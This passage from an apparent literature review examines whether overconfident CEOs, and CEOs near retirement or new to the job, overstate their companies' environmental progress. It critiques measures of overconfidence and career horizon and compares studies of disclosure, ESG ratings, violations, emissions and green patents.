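The evidence for Holder67 was weaker. Kaplan and colleagues used a looser version that requires only one delay, and it classified 25 of the 67 CEOs as overconfident. These CEOs scored significantly lower on only four of the 28 characteristics, and they did not score significantly lower on general ability.

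### Press descriptions, forecasts and wording

Malmendier and Tate later introduced a press-based measure, which compares how often articles describe a CEO as confident or optimistic with how often they use words like cautious or conservative. It correlates with the option-holding measure, but journalists base much of their impression of a CEO on the CEO's own announcements. A CEO who promises to eliminate the company's emissions by 2030 will probably strike reporters as confident, and the promise would then help raise the overconfidence score that is supposed to explain it.

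Forecast errors come closer to the definition of overconfidence because they compare an expectation with what happened. Kaplan and colleagues counted a forecast of earnings per share as too high if the bottom of its range was above the actual result. If actual earnings were $1.90, a forecast of $2.00 to $2.20 would count as too high, but a forecast of $1.80 to $2.40 would not, although both have a midpoint of $2.10. Like the Longholders, CEOs who forecast too high tended to score lower on general ability. Kaplan and colleagues also treated a company's use of a single figure instead of a range as a sign of overprecision, but found no consistent relation between this and the grades. This fits Moore and Healy's point that overestimation and overprecision are different errors.

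Luck affects forecast errors too. *When Confidence Backfires* (2025), a study of Chinese companies, uses a similar test as one of its alternative measures. The test classifies managers as overconfident if their forecasts were too high more often than too low. A manager who makes five unbiased forecasts has a 50% chance of getting that label.

Earnings forecasts are also public claims, and a CEO can inflate them on purpose. If the same CEOs exaggerate both profits and environmental progress, researchers can't tell from the correlation alone whether those CEOs are overconfident or dishonest.

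A more basic problem with measures based on wording is that optimism may be justified by a good year, or may reflect a lawyer's edits or a communications department's taste, rather than a CEO's overconfidence. *Managerial overconfidence, corporate social responsibility activities, and financial constraints* (2020), for example, uses a program called Diction to score the optimism of the section of American annual reports in which management discusses results. The study then compares these scores with companies' social responsibility activities, so the outcome it measures is conduct rather than wording.

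The method becomes circular if the outcome is also the tone of a company's reports. Suppose that

measured confidence = CEO's belief + house style

tone of environmental report = environmental record + house style

and that the CEO's belief has nothing to do with the company's environmental record. If all three ingredients are independent and vary equally, the two measures will still have a correlation of 0.5, entirely because of house style. A new head of communications who replaced "problem" with "opportunity" everywhere could make the CEO look more overconfident and the company look more like a greenwasher on the same day.

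### The pay of the top three managers

Many Chinese studies measure overconfidence by the share of managers' total pay that goes to the three highest paid. The idea comes from Hayward and Hambrick (1997), who compared the CEO's pay with other executives' and argued that a large gap reflects the CEO's sense of self-importance. *When Confidence Backfires* uses the top-three version, which measures a group rather than one person's beliefs, because detailed pay figures are often unavailable in China and two or three people there often share the decisions that a Western CEO would make.

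A high pay share may simply mean that the top managers are powerful enough to pay themselves well. *When Confidence Backfires* treats power as part of the justification for using pay share to measure overconfidence, citing research in which the experience of power made people overconfident. But power can also affect what a company publishes without changing anyone's beliefs. The study finds less environmental disclosure where the pay share is higher. Researchers can't tell from the pay share whether this is because overconfident managers see no need to disclose or because powerful managers can ignore people who ask them to.

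The number of managers also affects the figure. If all managers earn the same, the top three receive 60% of the total pay at a company with five managers and 25% at a company with twelve, so the first company would look far more overconfident.

*When Confidence Backfires* reports similar results with other measures, which makes the pay share's flaws less damaging, but these measures also have flaws. One classes a company as overconfident if its investment is in the top fifth of its industry that year. About a fifth of companies will therefore always count as overconfident, however modest their managers are, and some of them may be investing heavily in cleaner equipment. Another classes managers as overconfident if they have sharply increased their shareholdings, which is closer to the logic of the option-holding measure. In a study of patents, *Corporate and Green Innovation in China* (Kang,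 2025) also adapts Holder67 to Chinese data on CEOs' holdings. Holdings seem a better guide than pay because managers risk their own money, though state ownership and restrictions on selling could also affect how much they hold.

### Age, years to 65 and decision horizon

The simplest measure of career horizon is the CEO's age, which many researchers subtract from 65. In a linear regression, the two versions give the same estimate with opposite signs. Both also pick up differences between generations, because a 64-year-old and a 44-year-old may think differently about the environment for reasons unrelated to retirement.

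Years to 65 measures how much of a CEO's career is left, rather than how long the CEO will stay in the current job. Ruth has 20 years until she turns 65, but at the earlier model's departure rate of about 14% a year, she has only a 5% chance of still running the same company then. The 20 years matter for her career concerns, but they are a much weaker guide to whether she will still be there when a pledge falls due.

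Antia, Pantzalis and Park (2010), in *CEO decision horizon and firm performance*, tried to measure how long a CEO can expect to stay in the job. The formula that later studies usually credit to them is

decision horizon = (industry median tenure − CEO's tenure) + (industry median age − CEO's age)

A CEO who is younger than others in the industry, or newer to the job, gets a higher score. A score of zero means a typical horizon for the industry, not zero years. In this example, the industry's median CEO is 57 and has served for six years. The table compares that CEO with Ruth, Frank (the 63-year-old newcomer) and a 50-year-old who founded the company 25 years ago.

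| CEO | Years to 65 | Calculation | Decision horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20 | (6 − 10) + (57 − 45) | 8 |
| Median CEO | 8 | (6 − 6) + (57 − 57) | 0 |
| Frank | 2 | (6 − 0) + (57 − 63) | 0 |
| Founder | 15 | (6 − 25) + (57 − 50) | −12 |

Ruth's score seems reasonable, but Frank's doesn't. He will retire in two years but gets the same score as someone with eight years left, because being new cancels out being old. The founder gets by far the shortest horizon but may not intend to leave.

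The formula goes wrong in these cases because it assumes that an extra year of tenure brings a CEO's departure closer by as much as an extra year of age does. That could be true on average if boards tend to replace CEOs after a certain time. But if CEOs leave at a constant rate, as in the earlier model, how long they have served doesn't help predict how much longer they will stay.

*Managerial Myopia and Sustainability Performance* (Alqaad, 2025) combines CEOs' age and expected tenure, adjusted for industry, into a measure of short-termism and relates it to American companies' environmental and social performance. Combining age and tenure makes it impossible to tell which of them is responsible for a result. Such a measure also can't separate the horizon problem from other changes that come with experience, such as the CEO becoming harder for the board to control.

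Some researchers measure short-termism from text instead. *Short-term thinking, long-term costs* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of the management discussion in Chinese annual reports with green patents. The comparison isn't circular, because patents measure what companies do.

### The gap between claims and performance

A measure of overstatement needs to cover both what a company says and what it does, but many studies measure only what it says. *When Confidence Backfires* scores environmental disclosure on 16 items, giving zero points for no information, one for information without monetary figures and two for information with them. The maximum is 24 points because some items can't earn two, and the average company gets about four. A company could raise its score by publishing an honest account of a toxic spill, so a low score doesn't show whether a company is honest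 or exaggerates. Greenwashing often consists of choosing which facts to reveal, as *Greenwashing's Dilemma* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2025) describes it, and a count of items can't show what a company left out.

To calculate a claims gap, researchers put the amount or tone of a company's disclosure on the same scale as a rating of its environmental performance, then subtract the rating from the disclosure score. If a company's disclosure is 2 standard deviations above its industry's average and its performance is 0.5 above, the gap is 1.5, and the researchers would suspect greenwashing. Because both scores are relative to the industry average, the gap misses exaggeration that all companies in an industry share equally. It also understates exaggeration when raters rely partly on what companies disclose, as they often do. If a company exaggerates by 1 standard deviation and the rater believes half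 of it, the gap grows by only 0.5. Conversely, if a rater misses a company's real improvements, accurate claims will look inflated. Poor performance also widens the gap, so a CEO trait associated with it will seem to predict greenwashing even if the trait has no effect on what the company says. Measured emissions would avoid some of these problems, but they cover only one part of a company's environmental record.

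## Do overconfident CEOs overstate environmental progress?

Very few studies have tested whether overconfident CEOs overstate their companies' environmental progress. The best of them found a wider gap between what companies say and what they do under overconfident CEOs, but it covered corporate social responsibility as a whole, not just the environment. Most of the other research measures what companies disclose, how raters score them, how much they emit or how often they break environmental rules. None of these measures alone can show whether a company's claims are accurate.

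### Tests that compare words with deeds

*CEO overconfidence and CSR decoupling* (Su and Sauerwald, 2019) compared the tone of S&P 500 companies' CSR reports from 2006 to 2014 with the companies' social performance. Companies with overconfident CEOs published reports that were more optimistic relative to their performance. CSR also includes matters such as the treatment of employees, so some of these companies may have exaggerated their staff training but described their emissions accurately.

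Su and Sauerwald treat this kind of decoupling as a mistake that a company's own board can correct, whereas earlier researchers had mostly treated it as opportunism that outsiders have to restrain. They found that overconfidence was less strongly linked to decoupling when outside directors had expertise in CSR and a financial stake in the company. We would expect this if the CEO sincerely believes the report, because a director who knows how long it takes to replace a fleet of diesel lorries can explain why the plan won't work. But we would also expect it if the CEO knows the report is wrong, because the same director would be harder to fool.

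A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that overconfident CEOs make bolder claims, since poor performance widens it too. The figures below are invented and are given in standard deviations above or below the average company.

| CEO | Tone of reports | Performance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boasts | +0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Neglects CSR | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Neglects CSR and says less about it | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
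| Boasts and invests | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |

Every CEO in the table except the one who boasts and invests gives readers too favorable an impression, but only one of those three does so by boasting. Su and Sauerwald's result could come from any mixture of the three. Separate evidence on what overconfident CEOs' companies do and what they disclose can help narrow down the explanation.

A second test had the opposite result. *To what extent does the personality trait of CEOs influence greenwashing behaviours* (2026), a thesis on American listed companies from 2007 to 2022, tests whether greenwashing is linked to seven CEO traits: the "Big Five" personality traits, narcissism and overconfidence. The hypothesis was that overconfident CEOs would greenwash more, but they greenwashed less. Most of the other traits had no significant direct link with greenwashing. Testing seven unrelated traits at the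 usual 5% threshold gives a 30% chance that at least one will look significant by luck, so this result is weak evidence even before considering how the thesis measured greenwashing.

*Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of European companies before the EU made sustainability reporting mandatory, concludes that which firms look like greenwashers depends on the proxy a researcher chooses. If two ratings of a company's performance differ, the same positive report can look honest against one and inflated against the other. Su and Sauerwald and the thesis could therefore reach different results even if they had studied the same companies.

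*Same Firms, Different Verdicts* also found narrower gaps at companies that used more renewable energy and invested more in environmental equipment. This may explain the thesis's surprising result. If overconfident CEOs invest more in green technology, as Galasso and Simcoe's patent data suggest they do in technology generally, their companies may have more real progress to report.

One study of CSR as a whole and one thesis are limited evidence, given how much research there is on overconfident CEOs. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Kreinhop, 2026) reviewed 62 studies and found positive, negative, nonlinear and conditional effects. Most of the studies rely on aggregate CSR indicators, which can't show whether a particular claim was true.

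### Ratings and the insurance theory

American studies mostly find that companies with overconfident CEOs get worse CSR ratings. Bilney (2017), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and CEO Confidence (Digest Summary)*, describes a study by McCarthy, Oliver and Song, who identified overconfident CEOs by their stock options and took the ratings from KLD. The link was stronger for ratings grouped under community, diversity, the environment and human rights than for those grouped under governance, employee relations and product quality. Product quality ratings were higher under overconfident CEOs. *Overconfident CEOs are less socially responsible*, an article in The Conversation that is apparently the researchers' own account of the same work, gives the sample as 2,138 American companies with 3,478 CEOs.

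The usual explanation is that a good CSR record works like insurance. Tang, Qian and colleagues, in *How CEO Hubris Affects Corporate Social (Ir)responsibility*, cite a study of 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies, which found that socially responsible companies were better protected from the reactions of customers, employees and others. Suppose a CSR programme costs $3 million a year and would prevent $40 million in lost sales after a scandal. If the chance of a scandal is 10% a year, the programme saves an average of $4 million a year, which is more than it costs. A CEO who puts the chance at 5% expects it to save only $2 million a year and cancels it.

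The insurance theory predicts that overconfident CEOs will do less CSR and also say less about it. A good reputation protects a company whether or not the company deserves it, but an overconfident CEO doesn't think the company needs protecting, and so has less reason to boast. The theory doesn't explain an optimistic report, unless the report just reflects the CEO's own optimism.

Tang and colleagues tested the theory on S&P 1500 companies from 2001 to 2010. They studied hubris, or extreme self-confidence and pride, which researchers often equate with overconfidence. Their results largely supported the prediction that companies with hubristic CEOs would do fewer socially responsible things and more irresponsible ones. The pattern was weaker at companies that depended more on outsiders' goodwill, such as small ones with few spare resources. This makes sense if hubristic CEOs neglect social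 responsibility because they think they can manage without outside support, since these companies clearly need it.

*Managerial overconfidence, corporate social responsibility activities, and financial constraints* comes close to testing overstatement, though it wasn't designed to. It covers American companies from 1994 to 2016 and finds that those whose management wrote more optimistically in the annual report did less CSR. But that optimism was about business results, and a company can be hopeful about sales while being candid about pollution.

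The results of a larger international study match those of most of the American studies. In *Managerial overconfidence and corporate environmental, social, and governance performance*, Ogundipe, Daugaard and colleagues (2026) studied data from 51 countries from 2009 to 2018 and found weaker environmental policies, poorer social outcomes and more governance controversies under overconfident CEOs. They argue that these CEOs undervalue the insurance and that their appetite for risk explains part of the result.

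Some Chinese studies find the opposite. Du, Zhu and Ye report that overconfidence had a positive effect on ESG performance at Chinese listed companies from 2013 to 2022 (*Managers' overconfidence, institutional investors' shareholding, and corporate ESG performance*). Abdelwahab, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that, from 2007 to 2022, overconfident CEOs were more inclined to push for changes in ESG performance, especially at state-owned companies and where institutional investors were closely involved (*The Effect of CEO Overconfidence on Corporate ESG Performance*).

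A company's ESG score can rise without its environmental record improving. *Behavioural biases and corporate sustainability* (2025), a thesis on 210 European and British companies, found that managerial overconfidence raised overall sustainability scores but had no effect on environmental performance. The improvement came from the social and governance parts. Some of the higher Chinese scores could even result from overstatement, since raters rely partly on what companies publish.

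### Violations

Records of violations are harder for a company to influence than ratings. In *Does overconfident CEO lead to corporate environmental misconducts?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) counted how often each company appeared each year in the records of the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, a Chinese nonprofit that gathers reports of violations from government monitoring and the media. The mining company Zijin, for instance, was listed once for leaking toxic water into a river in 2010. Across 24,828 firm-years from 2004 to 2016, companies with overconfident CEOs had more violations.

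Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens because overconfident CEOs underestimate both the risks of breaking the rules and the pressure from people who object. Others explain low ratings in a similar way. The link was weaker at companies with more independent boards and stronger where the CEO also chaired the board. Zhang and colleagues had expected large shareholders to restrain overconfident CEOs too, but the link was stronger where ownership was more concentrated. This does not fit the idea that closer supervision always helps, though large shareholders may care more about profits than pollution.

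American evidence on finance chiefs is similar. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Over confidence in finance bosses leads to environmental rule-breaking*, a study of nearly 600 companies from 2006 to 2022 found that those with overconfident chief financial officers had more environmental violations. The researchers controlled for industry, which was important because air transport and petroleum companies broke environmental rules about 62% of the time, compared with 10.6% for technology and telecom companies. If the controls were imperfect, even a modest tendency for overconfident people to work in oil could distort the result.

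Both studies measure detected misconduct, not what the companies said about it. They do suggest that companies with overconfident managers have more to hide. If an overconfident CEO had made a company pollute more than average, the company would be overstating its environmental record by calling itself an average polluter, even if the CEO had no part in writing the report.

### Emissions

The emissions results are more favourable to overconfident CEOs. Kwabi, Fulgence and Adamolekun, in *CEO hubris and corporate carbon footprint*, analyzed 160,115 firm-years from 41 countries between 2000 and 2021. Using a model that controls for country and sector, they calculated that a one-standard-deviation increase in their overconfidence index went with 14.1% lower greenhouse gas emissions. The same calculation gives only 1.8% in their fixed-effects model, which is meant to control for other lasting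 differences between companies as well. The link between overconfidence and emissions relative to a company's assets did not shrink in this way.

A bigger problem is that the index mostly measures power. CEOs get a point for each of five things: taking a large share of top executives' pay, having served a long time, owning a large stake, chairing the board, and holding several outside directorships while company insiders fill many of the board's own seats. Kwabi and colleagues argue that power makes CEOs overconfident. But on a scale from 0 to 1, their index averages 0.96 in Japan and 0.31 in the United States. This gap seems much more likely to come from differences in how the two countries organize their companies than from Japanese CEOs being three times as overconfident as American ones.

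Das and Saha (2025), in *Leading Organisational Sustainability*, avoid this problem by using stock options to identify optimistic CEOs, whose companies tended to emit less. They distinguish optimism, a general expectation that things will turn out well, from overconfidence, which concerns one's own abilities. An options measure can't really separate the two, because a CEO may hold options out of faith in the company, the economy or themselves.

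Das and Saha break emissions into three scopes, which is useful for judging environmental claims. Scope 1 emissions come from things the company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and vehicles, and Scope 2 emissions come from producing the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions, including those from suppliers and customers, and is often the largest part. Optimism was linked most strongly with Scopes 1 and 2 and more weakly with Scope 3.

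A CEO who announces a real cut in Scope 1 and 2 emissions might still give a misleading impression. Suppose a carmaker's foundry emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If the company sells the foundry and buys the same castings from the new owner, its Scope 1 emissions fall by 100,000 tonnes and its Scope 3 emissions rise by about as much. The company could then accurately announce a large cut in emissions from its own operations without any benefit to the climate. Das and Saha don't show that optimistic CEOs do this, but it would produce a stronger result for Scopes 1 and 2. So would CEOs having more control over their own factories than over other people's, which is Das and Saha's explanation.

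### Disclosure

Overconfident CEOs could disclose more, because they expect praise and see little risk, or less, because they see no need to explain anything to outsiders. *When Confidence Backfires* covers Chinese companies from 2008 to 2022 and finds that an increase of one standard deviation in the top three managers' pay share went with 6.7% less disclosure than average, or about a quarter of a point out of 24.

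The association was nearly three times as large before the study controlled for characteristics such as company size and ownership. So most of the raw difference reflected the kind of company rather than the pay share, and unmeasured characteristics could account for some of the rest. *When Confidence Backfires* addresses this partly by predicting each company's overconfidence from the average at companies in the same province and industry. This works only if the local average affects a company's disclosure solely through its own managers' overconfidence. But a province where bosses take most of the pay might also have officials who don't insist on much disclosure.

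The link was stronger at companies with more executives who had environmental experience. The study's explanation is that these executives overrate their ability to handle environmental risks themselves, but they could be judging it correctly. The link was also stronger in more competitive industries, supposedly because overconfident managers there fail to see how much they need other people's support. Tang and colleagues found that competition weakened the link between hubris and CSR, supposedly because it forced hubristic CEOs to notice that need. Both findings could be right, since the outcomes and countries differ, but they give little support to an explanation that fits either result.

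*When Confidence Backfires* also found a weaker link where local governments emphasized the environment more in their annual work reports, and where the press was more critical of the company. Outside pressure may therefore make overconfident managers disclose more, but not necessarily more accurately, since a company could respond to criticism by publishing additional flattering facts.

According to *When Confidence Backfires*, Lee (2021) found that overconfident CEOs in South Korea were more likely to report greenhouse gas emissions voluntarily. This conflicts with the Chinese study less than it seems to, because Lee looked at whether a company disclosed its emissions, not how much environmental information it published. A company that released only one emissions figure would count as a discloser in Lee's study but score very low in the Chinese one. *When Confidence Backfires* also mentions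 a study by He and colleagues of China's low-carbon pilot regions, which found poorer carbon disclosure under overconfident managers. That study is closer to Lee's subject, but it looks at the quality of the information and uses the pay-share measure.

Joining a green initiative is another way to make a public statement, and overconfident bank CEOs seem slower to do it. *Ego versus Environment?* (Ongena, Aboah Addo and Pathan, 2025) studied when banks joined the United Nations Environment Programme Finance Initiative, using about 13,000 bank-years from the last 25 years. Banks with overconfident CEOs were 15% less likely to join in a given year. If an ordinary bank had a 10% chance of joining each year, a bank with an overconfident CEO would have an 8.5% chance. After ten years, 65% of the ordinary banks would have joined, compared with 59% of the banks with overconfident CEOs. The effect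 was stronger at large and profitable banks, which fits Tang and colleagues' idea that hubristic CEOs ignore outsiders most when they need them least.

Ongena and colleagues treat the delay as a barrier to sustainability. It could also mean less greenwashing, if some of the banks that joined promptly did little afterwards. A CEO who stays out of green initiatives and publishes few environmental facts doesn't resemble the boastful CEO in the table. The Chinese disclosure and bank results better fit the CEO who neglects CSR and says less about it. Su and Sauerwald's finding would still follow if performance fell by more than the tone did.

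### Why the findings conflict

Kreinhop attributes the mixed results to differences in context and in how researchers measure overconfidence and CSR. Comparing studies that share some of these features gives a rough idea of how much each one matters.

The outcome a study measures clearly matters. McCarthy, Oliver and Song and Das and Saha both studied American companies and identified overconfident CEOs from their stock options. McCarthy, Oliver and Song found that these CEOs' companies had worse CSR ratings, while Das and Saha found that they had lower emissions. The studies also used different samples and periods, but their results needn't conflict. A CEO who replaces old boilers to save fuel will reduce emissions, but may still neglect the community programmes and human rights policies that raters look for.

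Differences between countries cannot fully explain why overconfidence is linked to better ESG performance in some studies and worse in others. Chinese studies covering overlapping years link it both to better ESG performance and to less disclosure and more violations, so something besides the country must be responsible. An ambitious head of a state-owned company may be able to impress the government by pursuing its environmental goals, which could help explain why some results are better in China than elsewhere, but not why the Chinese results conflict. The Chinese and American studies of violations agree, although one examined CEOs and the other finance chiefs.

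The clearest evidence that the measure of overconfidence matters comes from a comparison within one study. When Kwabi and colleagues replaced their power index with a measure based on CEOs' options and share purchases, the link with emissions changed from negative to positive. The new link was tiny for total emissions, and the note to the results is inconsistent about which CEOs they describe, so this isn't good evidence that overconfident CEOs pollute more. But the reversal suggests that the headline result is about CEOs' power rather than their overconfidence.

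Some measures may also confuse overconfidence with narcissism. Tang and colleagues point out that narcissists constantly need applause, while hubristic CEOs care less about outside recognition. A separate paper, *The differential effects of CEO narcissism and hubris on corporate social responsibility* (Tang, Mack and Chen, 2018), is about this contrast. The difference matters more for what CEOs claim than for what they do, because a narcissist has an obvious reason to exaggerate the company's green achievements, whereas a CEO who is merely overconfident may not care about being admired. A large pay gap or flattering press coverage could be a sign of either trait, so a study that uses them might find greenwashing and attribute it to the wrong trait.

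Studies can also reach conflicting results if the relationship isn't a straight line. Suppose a little overconfidence encourages a CEO to try new technology, but a lot of it leads to neglect. Performance would then rise with overconfidence up to a point and fall beyond it. A study that fits a straight line would find a positive effect if most of its CEOs were only slightly overconfident, and a negative one if most were very overconfident. Many measures only classify CEOs as overconfident or not, so they can't detect this pattern.

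Power is the most troublesome of these complications because separate evidence suggests that it affects the accuracy of claims. *CEO power and corporate social responsibility decoupling* found more decoupling under powerful CEOs at American companies from 2002 to 2017. Wang, Zhao and Liu's *Blinded by power* found that managerial power increased greenwashing in 15,318 observations of Chinese listed companies from 2009 to 2023. So a researcher who used pay share to measure overconfidence and found more greenwashing might only be measuring the effect of power. Power also tends to grow with time in the job, and Kwabi and colleagues' index counts long service as a sign of overconfidence, so the apparent effect of personality may be partly due to tenure.

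## Do career horizon and tenure predict overstated claims?

The most direct evidence comes from China, where companies greenwash more when their managers have less time left in their careers. This may reflect lower spending more than bolder claims. Direct tests of CEO tenure are harder to find. Researchers have mostly studied how much new CEOs disclose and how their companies are rated.

### Years left and greenwashing

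*Managerial decision horizon and corporate greenwashing* (Yu, Qiu and Qiao, 2025) studied listed Chinese companies from 2011 to 2021 and found more greenwashing where managers had shorter decision horizons. The result held with instrumental variables, which are meant to isolate differences in horizon unrelated to the company's other characteristics. It also held in a Heckman model, which corrects for possible bias in how companies came to be in the sample.

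Lower environmental investment explained part of the link. Suppose two chemical companies both tell investors they are cleaning up their wastewater. One manager has ten years left and spends 100 million yuan on treatment plants, while the other has two years left and spends 30 million. The second company's claim is more inflated, even though both managers said the same thing. This is the horizon problem applied to pollution control instead of research. Lower investment was only one of the channels, so bolder claims could explain some of the rest.

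The link was stronger at companies that were short of finance, which makes sense if managers who have to cut something start with spending that pays off after they leave. It was weaker at companies whose sites investors visited more often, since visitors can check, for example, whether a treatment plant exists. It was also weaker at companies with a higher proportion of women among their executives.

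Measures of decision horizon usually combine a manager's age with time in the job, so it's hard to attribute a result like this one to approaching retirement alone. *Managerial myopia, technological innovation, and greenwashing* instead measures short-termism from the wording of management's discussion of results. In 7,428 Chinese observations from 2012 to 2022, it finds more greenwashing at companies whose managers score higher on this measure. A 40-year-old under pressure to meet this year's profit target could easily use the same wording, so the study is weak evidence about career horizon. House style could also distort the result, as it can with measures of overconfidence based on wording.

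People may also be more likely to believe CEOs who are close to retirement. In *CEOs’ career horizon and CSR reputation of firms*, Agnihotri and Bhattacharya followed 276 Indian manufacturers for six years and found that the press wrote more favourably about a company's social responsibility when its CEO had a shorter career horizon. They argue that people see such CEOs as altruistic, presumably because someone about to retire has little left to gain. If so, people would be less suspicious of an exaggerated pledge from Frank, the 63-year-old newcomer, than of the same pledge from 45-year-old Ruth. But the study didn't test whether the companies deserved the favourable coverage.

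### Years left and environmental conduct

Kang found that companies with retiring CEOs committed less to social responsibility, which also suggests that effort falls near retirement. But the results of other studies of conduct are much less consistent.

Cabreros and colleagues found that European companies' ESG scores rose with CEO age to a peak at about 53.5 and then fell. The environmental part of the score peaked at 56.5, and governance had no clear peak. The sample of 7,982 firm-years from 991 companies is large enough to detect a very small effect, and this one is very small. By their estimates, a company with a 65-year-old CEO scores about 1.3 points out of 100 below the peak, while the standard deviation of the scores is about 19 points. On the environmental part, Frank's age would put his company 0.6 points below the peak and Ruth's would put hers 1.8 points below, so the model predicts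 slightly better environmental conduct under Frank, who is about to retire.

The model also doesn't hold the company constant, so it partly compares companies that choose CEOs in their fifties with companies that choose older or younger ones. These companies may differ in other ways.

Cabreros and colleagues also tested whether CEOs use ESG to protect themselves from risk. They expected the peak to come later at companies outperforming their industry, where CEOs have more to lose, and earlier at companies underperforming it, but the timing didn't change. They conclude that reputation matters more to these CEOs than risk. This is relevant to greenwashing because an exaggerated claim can improve a reputation, at least until someone checks it.

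The advantage of young CEOs seems clearer in emissions data. Le, Nguyen and Gregoriou (2024), in *CEO age and corporate environmental policies*, matched CEOs' ages to 12,512 plant-years of American greenhouse gas records from 2010 to 2022. Plants emitted about 2.1% more carbon dioxide when the CEO was 10% older, for example 55 instead of 50. Plants whose CEO was 51 or younger emitted about 12% less than those whose CEO was over 60.

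Some of the difference in emissions may come from a difference in output. Before any controls, plants under younger CEOs emitted 10% less carbon dioxide, but they also generated 10% less electricity. The main regressions control for the company's size but not for the plant's output. But the plants under younger CEOs also ran more efficiently and relied more on gas, and their companies spent more on reducing pollution, so output probably isn't the whole explanation. None of this shows whether older CEOs described their emissions less accurately.

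British evidence for a horizon effect is weak. In *Do CEO career dynamics matter in environmental management?*, Al-Najjar and Abualqumboz (2023) studied 164 large listed companies and counted how many of eight environmental policies each had, such as an environmental management team or a policy on eco-design. Companies had about 0.15 more policies for each additional ten years before their CEO turned 70. This link was only marginally significant, and it was no longer even that once they controlled for the company's finances and board. When they sorted CEOs into four groups by horizon, the group closest to retirement had the best environmental management.

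Studies of green technology more often favour CEOs who are close to retirement. Joo and colleagues found the U shape they had predicted in 105 American oil and gas companies from 2003 to 2017. They scored each company's patents by

(renewable energy patents − pollution-reduction patents) / (total of both)

The score first fell and then rose as CEOs approached 70, which Joo and colleagues took as the usual retirement age. It measures the mix of green patents, not the number. A company with six renewable patents and two for reducing pollution would score 0.5. If it stopped its pollution work and filed only the six renewable patents, its score would rise to 1 even though it had produced fewer green inventions.

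Ortiz-de-Mandojana, Bansal and Aragón-Correa (2019), in *Older and Wiser*, studied investment in environmentally responsible technology by American electricity producers. They argued that CEOs take a longer view when they have a short career horizon, a long tenure, a large stake in the company or little short-term pay, and the data supported three of the four predictions. Joo and colleagues count it as evidence that executives near retirement invest more in renewable energy. The study had only 150 observations over three years, but they covered nearly two-thirds of the sector.

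*The Greyer the Greener* found that older CEOs of listed companies in China promoted more green innovation than younger ones over 12 years. Its explanations include older CEOs' greater power and ability, which they could have without thinking about retirement.

### What departing CEOs might want to be remembered for

Legacy concerns could explain why retiring CEOs seem to neglect social responsibility in some studies and invest in clean technology in others. ESG ratings cover many routine policies, but a CEO is probably more likely to be remembered for building the company's first offshore wind farm than for improving its waste sorting. A CEO thinking about a legacy could therefore neglect routine programmes and put the money into one conspicuous project. *The Greyer the Greener* found that the link between age and green innovation was stronger at companies with more media visibility, which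 would fit this explanation.

Joo and colleagues add an explanation based on timing. CEOs with many years left need quick successes to establish themselves, so they prefer safe improvements such as better leak detection. Once their position is secure they can take some risks, and near the end of their careers they care more about their legacy. Busy directors and long-term institutional investors both flattened the U shape, as Joo and colleagues had expected. They reasoned that busy directors have little time to help with risky research, while long-term investors make such research safer for a CEO who is far from retirement.

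Legacy concerns can explain almost any result, which makes the theory hard to test. If retiring CEOs cut spending, we can say they were protecting their existing legacy, and if they raised it, that they were building a new one. For a fair test, researchers would have to specify in advance which projects serve a legacy, then compare them with routine projects under the same CEO. We would expect a departing utility CEO to fund a wind farm and neglect waste procedures. It would count against the theory if the CEO funded both or neglected both.

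The patent results may also reflect how long research takes. A patent that a company files shortly before its CEO retires may come from a project that the CEO approved in mid-career. Joo and colleagues compared patents with the CEO's horizon one year earlier, but research on a new source of energy may take longer than that to produce a patent.

Even if the legacy explanation is right, a CEO who builds a wind farm may exaggerate how much carbon it will save. None of these patent and investment studies compared what CEOs said about their projects with what the projects achieved.

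### Years served

According to George Mason University, Long Chen and three colleagues found that American companies with newer CEOs disclosed more about their corporate social responsibility (CSR). Across 9,248 firm-years of data, CEO tenure that was one standard deviation shorter went with up to 13.6% more CSR disclosure. The difference was larger at companies that got more attention from analysts and the press, and at those with more institutional investors.

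Lewis, Walls and Dowell (2014) similarly found that companies with newly appointed CEOs were more likely to respond to the Carbon Disclosure Project, which asks companies to report their emissions and climate plans.

These results fit the theory of career concerns, because investors are still forming an opinion of a new CEO. But new CEOs can make an impression through more than disclosure, and their companies also seem to behave better. *CEO tenure and corporate social responsibility performance* (Chen, Zhou and Zhu, 2019) found that American companies' CSR performance from 1999 to 2013 was significantly higher early in a CEO's tenure than later. The pattern was stronger where the CEO could expect to stay longer and where the board was more independent. Frank should therefore be a weaker example of the pattern than a new CEO aged 45.

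The British study appears to agree but actually doesn't. Al-Najjar and Abualqumboz report an inverted U between tenure and environmental management, and describe CEOs who start out enthusiastic and soon lose interest. The peak of such a curve depends on two numbers in the regression:

peak = (coefficient on tenure) / (2 × size of the coefficient on tenure squared)

In the fullest model of the eight policies, the peak comes at 0.0152 / (2 × 0.000455), or about 17 years of tenure. For the broader environmental score, it comes at about 21 years. The average CEO in the sample had served 6.2 years, and only a fifth had served nine or more, so for nearly all of them, environmental management was still improving with tenure. The model predicts an increase of about half a policy between the first and sixth years.

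This is nearly the opposite of the American result. The countries may differ, but a simpler possibility is that the result comes from a trend over time, because the equation that Al-Najjar and Abualqumboz set out has no term for the calendar year. If British companies were adopting more environmental policies each year anyway, the estimated effect of a CEO's growing experience could reflect that trend. Some trend seems likely, since Britain made greenhouse gas reporting mandatory for large and medium-sized listed companies in 2013.

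### Honest signals and cheap talk

A new CEO who publishes a long environmental report may be running a cleaner company or may just be advertising. Economists call a message a signal if it is harder or more expensive to send for people who don't deserve the good impression it gives. Cheap talk takes about the same effort and money for everyone, usually very little.

Suppose a good report raises a new CEO's reputation by 4 points. The drawbacks of publishing it are equivalent to losing 1 point at a company with a good record and 6 at a company with a poor one, where auditors or journalists would probably expose the exaggerations. Only the CEO of the company with the good record publishes, so readers can trust the report. If nobody checks, the drawbacks fall to 1 point at the other company too. Both CEOs then publish, and readers can't tell from the reports which company is cleaner.

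Some evidence suggests that new CEOs' disclosures are honest signals. Companies with new CEOs disclosed more and had better CSR performance, although these findings come from different studies and raters often rely on what companies disclose. Long Chen's team also found that companies that disclosed more than average later became more profitable, especially under newer CEOs, and concluded that the signal worked as intended.

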